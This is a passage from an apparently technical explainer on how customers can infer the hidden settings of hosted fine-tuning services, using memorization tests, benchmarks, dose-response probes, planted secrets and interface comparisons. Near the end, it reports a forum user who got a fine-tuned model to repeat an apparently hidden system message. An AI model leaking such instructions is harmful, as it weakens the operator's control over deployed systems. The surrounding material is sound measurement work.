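| 800 | 98% | 98% |
| 1,600 | 77% | 93% |
| 3,200 | 28% | 54% |
| 6,400 | 0% | 0% |

With 3,200 strings, the adapter seemed half as large after the short run as after the long one. The long run made about 320 passes over that file (calculated here), and the adapter was still storing more when the run ended. Training on the 2.5-million-token file for the same number of passes would cost about $20,000.

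With 6,400 strings, the adapter stored nothing measurable. A pretrained model starts out worse than chance on random tokens because it was trained to predict real language, and fine-tuning has to undo this before any memorization shows. A customer who made the file too large might conclude that the job hadn't trained the model at all.

The learning rate can have the same effect. An attention-only adapter on this model stored 0.53 bits per parameter at a rate of 1e-3 and nothing at 3e-3, while an adapter on the feed-forward matrices stored about 2.3 at both rates. A small adapter may also memorize slowly. In *Memorization for Good* (2023), GPT-2 with 10,000 trainable parameters took 1,673 epochs to memorize messages of 3,000 tokens, and with 100,000 it took 184. Both had enough capacity, but a test that stopped after 200 epochs would have shown this only for the larger one.

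The best control is to vary the file size while keeping the batch size, multiplier and number of epochs the same. Each string then appears equally often in every job, and the larger files get more updates. If the loss on the smallest file also stays well above zero, training was too weak to measure the adapter's capacity. If it falls close to zero and the total number of stored bits stops growing with file size, the adapter is probably full. Tan and colleagues saw this pattern with their rank-16 adapter, which stored 620,000, 620,000 and 653,000 bits from files containing 1.4, 2.9 and 5.8 million bits.

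The customer should then repeat the largest job with twice as many epochs. In Tan and colleagues' longest runs, doubling the number of steps added only 2% to 7% to the total. A much larger increase would mean that the adapter had not yet reached its capacity.

Even a clear memorization result gives only a range for the adapter's size. A total of 42 million memorized bits could come from 21 million parameters at 2.0 bits each or 12 million at 3.4 (calculated here). Converting either parameter count to a rank also requires knowing which matrices have adapters.

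An ordinary training file is unlikely to fill an adapter. Thinking Machines estimated that typical training text holds around 1 bit of information per token, so an adapter with room for 42 million bits could absorb about 42 million tokens. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) found that an adapter's capacity is finite under a fixed training setup and that a higher rank moves the saturation point. On real data, Thinking Machines found that lower-rank adapters began to learn more slowly after a certain number of steps, but their loss didn't settle at a distinct floor. The loss curve of an ordinary job is therefore unlikely to show a sharp bend that reveals the rank.

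### Do the two methods leave different models?

If LoRA and full fine-tuning produced models that behaved differently, a customer could tell which method was used without filling the adapter. Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) compared the two on Llama-2-7B in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*. They trained the model on programming and mathematics, then tested how well it had learned the new skill and how well it still answered common-sense and science questions.

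After training on about 73 million tokens of programming questions and answers, the models solved the following shares of a set of programming problems:

| Method | Score | Epoch |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 16 | 0.358 | 4 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 0.417 | 4 |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 0.498 | 4 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.497 | 8 |

A high-rank adapter therefore learned as much as full fine-tuning. In mathematics, rank 64 was nearly enough, with 0.624 against 0.642.

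The programming data also caused more forgetting with full fine-tuning than with an adapter. The fully trained model scored 0.414 on the common-sense and science questions, against 0.509 for a rank-64 adapter. But after 16 epochs of training on mathematics, full fine-tuning scored 0.559 and a rank-256 adapter 0.567. The gap ranged from almost ten percentage points to less than one, depending on the data and the rank.

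Later studies give mixed evidence on whether LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that LoRA forgets less even when both methods fit the new task equally well, so the difference can't be explained only by LoRA learning less. But at high learning rates, the LoRA models forgot more than the fully fine-tuned ones. In *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025), ordinary LoRA also caused a substantial drop in performance on earlier skills.

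These differences are too small and too variable to show which method a hosted service used. If a customer's model loses five points on general questions, the service could have used LoRA at a high learning rate or full fine-tuning at a low one. With a closed model, the customer has no copy trained by the other method to compare against. With an open model, reference runs could produce both versions, but the unknown learning rate would still affect the result.

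Biderman and colleagues also counted how many different programs each model wrote in 50 attempts at the same problem. Full fine-tuning produced the fewest, the original model the most, and LoRA fell in between. A customer could count distinct answers too, but longer training or a higher learning rate might also make the answers more uniform.

### FineTuneBench and the models that learned nothing

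*FineTuneBench* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested whether customers of OpenAI and Google could teach five models new facts. The facts were news from September 2024, details about fictional people, changes to medical guidelines and new names for functions in a programming library.

They left the learning rate at its default, set the batch size to 1, and trained for up to 30 epochs on new facts and 20 on updated ones. They then asked each model the training questions again, followed by new questions that required the same facts. The table gives the best accuracy at any number of epochs, first on the training questions and then on the new ones:

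| Model | News | Invented people | Medical changes | Code changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 100% / 98% | 100% / 89% | 96% / 54% | 100% / 18% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% / 66% | 99% / 35% | 60% / 36% | 100% / 6% |
| GPT-4o | 100% / 56% | 91% / 19% | 72% / 30% | 94% / 6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0% / 0% | 4% / 2% | 16% / 16% | 0% / 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 6% / 0% | 5% / 1% | 26% / 22% | 0% / 0% |

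The Gemini models still couldn't repeat the answers in the 50-question news file after 30 epochs, or 1,500 updates. Adapter capacity can't explain this, because at 20 bits per answer the whole file would need 1,000 bits, and even a rank-1 adapter on Llama 3.1 8B can store about 6 million (calculated here).

After training, the Gemini models mostly still answered questions about the invented people by denying that such a person existed. A very low effective learning rate would explain this, but Wu and colleagues suspected that fine-tuning was too weak to overcome the models' earlier training to refuse. A fault that connected customers to the original model would also produce these answers. The team tried other learning rates and batch sizes on a small scale and found either no improvement or slightly worse results. This counts against a low learning rate as the cause, but the team describes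 these trials as limited.

The difference between GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini is also hard to interpret. Both models memorized all the news, but GPT-4o answered only 56% of the rephrased questions, against 98% for GPT-4o mini. Wu and colleagues suggest that smaller models memorize new information more easily. OpenAI may also use a higher base learning rate for GPT-4o mini, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Training GPT-4o at several learning rate multipliers would show whether a higher learning rate closes the gap.

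The University of Cambridge's *Finetuning an OpenAI model*, a tutorial, used the medical questions to train GPT-4o mini for five epochs on 125 examples. The tutorial tested the original model and the three checkpoints that OpenAI saved:

| Version | Steps | Training questions | New questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 31% | 36% |
| After epoch 3 | 375 | 87% | 63% |
| After epoch 4 | 500 | 94% | 62% |
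| After epoch 5 | 625 | 94% | 66% |

Most of the learning happened by the end of the third epoch. With 125 questions, the sampling error on a score of 63% is about four points, so the three scores on new questions don't show a trend. The checkpoints also aren't equivalent to the results of separate jobs of three, four and five epochs. If the learning rate decays over the job, the first checkpoint comes from the middle of the schedule, whereas a three-epoch job would have reached the end.

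The tutorial's job record shows an automatic multiplier of 1.8, the same unusual value as the GPT-4o mini job with 3,700 examples. The value therefore probably depends more on the model or the date of the job than on the size of the file.

### Training a harmless habit at different strengths

A dose-response probe measures how a behaviour changes as training gets stronger. In one design, which is untested on a hosted service, the customer writes 400 ordinary conversations in which every answer begins with "Certainly". The customer then trains models on them at several multipliers and numbers of epochs, with the batch size fixed at 8 so that each epoch takes 50 steps. Finally, the customer asks each finished model 300 new questions and counts the answers that begin with "Certainly".

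Suppose the habit depends only on the multiplier $k$ times the number of epochs $E$, and its frequency is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{4-kE}}$$

The original model would show the habit about 2% of the time. The trained models would show it this often (calculated here, from made-up constants):

| Multiplier | 1 epoch | 2 epochs | 4 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 5% | 12% |
| 1 | 5% | 12% | 50% |
| 2 | 12% | 50% | 98% |
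| 4 | 50% | 98% | 100% |

Doubling the multiplier has the same effect as doubling the epochs, so the three jobs with $kE = 4$ all give 50%. Real jobs may depart from this pattern in ways that could reveal hidden settings. If the service raised every multiplier below 1 to 1, the top two rows would match. A fixed 50-step warmup would weaken short jobs more than long ones, so the three jobs with $kE = 4$ would instead give 12% for one epoch, 27% for two and 38% for four.

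The table can't show whether the service uses LoRA, because the same trade-off appears in the toy adapter described earlier, where the change in the weights depends almost entirely on the learning rate times the number of steps. The table also can't show the absolute learning rate, because no comparison between multipliers can.

A model may also learn less from repeated examples than from new ones. The customer can check this by comparing a four-epoch job on 400 conversations with a one-epoch job on 1,600 different ones. The customer has to set the same batch size manually for all these jobs, because the automatic batch size seems to grow with the number of epochs.

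Each frequency also has random error. With 300 answers, a frequency of 50% has a standard error of about three percentage points, and variation between seeds adds more. In Tan and colleagues' tests on simple addition, three runs of the same supervised job ended with accuracies between 93.5% and 96.0%. Running only the three $kE = 4$ jobs, with three seeds each, would use about 420,000 training tokens at 50 tokens per conversation and cost about $10 at GPT-4o's launch price (calculated here).

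Researchers could also add examples of the habit, opening replies with "Certainly", to the training data in their real experiments. If a model trained on documents picks up the habit but not the behaviour the documents were meant to cause, the job did change the model. The documents may still have needed stronger training, because a fixed opening word is much easier to learn than a new belief or disposition.

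### Planted secrets as proof of training

A customer can check whether the service trained the model on the file at all by planting random secrets in the file, such as an eight-digit code for a fictional user, and asking the finished model for them. A guess would be right about once in 90 million attempts, so one correct code is strong evidence that the service trained on the file and is running the trained weights.

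Tan and colleagues tested how often a secret must appear. They trained a rank-4 adapter on the half-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model, with about 2,000 prompts and three epochs. Each eight-digit code carried 26.4 bits:

| Appearances in the file | Average bits stored | Chance of giving the exact code (calculated here) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | About 1 in 4 million |
| 4 | 18.9 | About 1 in 180 |
| 16 | 23.8 | About 1 in 6 |

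The last column is calculated as if every code were stored equally well. That is unlikely, so some codes will be easier to recover than the column indicates and others harder. Even so, a code that appears only once is a poor test. Ten codes that each appear 16 times would add only 160 lines to a file, and the customer could prompt the model for each code several times. If different codes appeared 1, 4, 16 and 64 times, a single job would also show roughly how recovery changes with the number of appearances.

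If the output contains none of the codes, the learning rate may have been too low, or the service may be running the original model. The customer could repeat the job at a higher learning rate multiplier to see whether the codes appear.

This check needs supervised fine-tuning. Tan and colleagues also trained the adapter with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that rewards the model when it generates a correct answer, and the adapter stored none of the secrets. The model never produced one of the eight-digit codes by chance, so training never rewarded one. Planted codes would therefore be of little use on o4-mini or GPT-5 at Microsoft, which offers only reinforcement fine-tuning for those models.

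### One model, two interfaces

A habit can also seem weak because of how the customer queries the model. OpenAI has two main interfaces for querying models, the older Chat Completions and the newer Responses. *OpenAI Responses API changes models’ behavior* describes a model trained to write ungrammatically. About 10% of its answers through Responses contained errors, compared with almost 90% through Chat Completions.

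In the made-up dose-response example, a rise from 10% to 90% would take about 3.4 times as much training (calculated here). A customer who tested one model through Responses and another through Chat Completions could therefore mistake a difference between interfaces for a large difference in learning rate.

The researchers suspect that the two interfaces mark the parts of a conversation with different special tokens, so that a model trained with one set may not show its new behaviour with the other. OpenAI hasn't confirmed this. The researchers found no clear overall difference in their other models, though answers to some prompts differed. They recommend Chat Completions for fine-tuned models and say evaluations should probably use both interfaces.

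Images may cause a more serious failure. In *Inconsistent Fine-Tune Behavior*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, several users report that fine-tuned models behaved like the original models when given an image through the Responses API, but worked normally through Chat Completions. One user said that OpenAI had blamed a general lack of support for fine-tuned models in Responses. Another doubted this explanation, having just used fine-tuned text models there without trouble.

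The second user also got a model to repeat what appeared to be a hidden message from OpenAI, placed before the customer's instructions. It contained the model's knowledge cutoff and rules about identifying people in images. Models can invent such text, but if this message was real, the fine-tuned model was receiving instructions that weren't in its training file. Testing the model from before fine-tuning with the same questions and interface would show which behaviour comes from the hidden message alone, though the message might also weaken behaviour learned in fine-tuning.

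Hidden training data would be a bigger problem, because the model could then learn something that the customer never included. A researcher who asked OpenAI's support about this reported that they clearly denied it, saying that the fine-tuning process adds no examples or hidden system prompts. The researcher was using ordinary fine-tuning of GPT-4o but asked only about "the fine-tuning API", so OpenAI may not have had that kind of job specifically in mind. The denial doesn't necessarily conflict with the forum report, which describes a message added when customers query a model.

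The Cambridge job provides a small independent check. With 125 examples and a batch size of 1, the checkpoints after the third and fourth epochs should come at steps 375 and 500, and they did. This rules out extra examples in that job, unless OpenAI mixed them into the same batches or left their steps out of the count.
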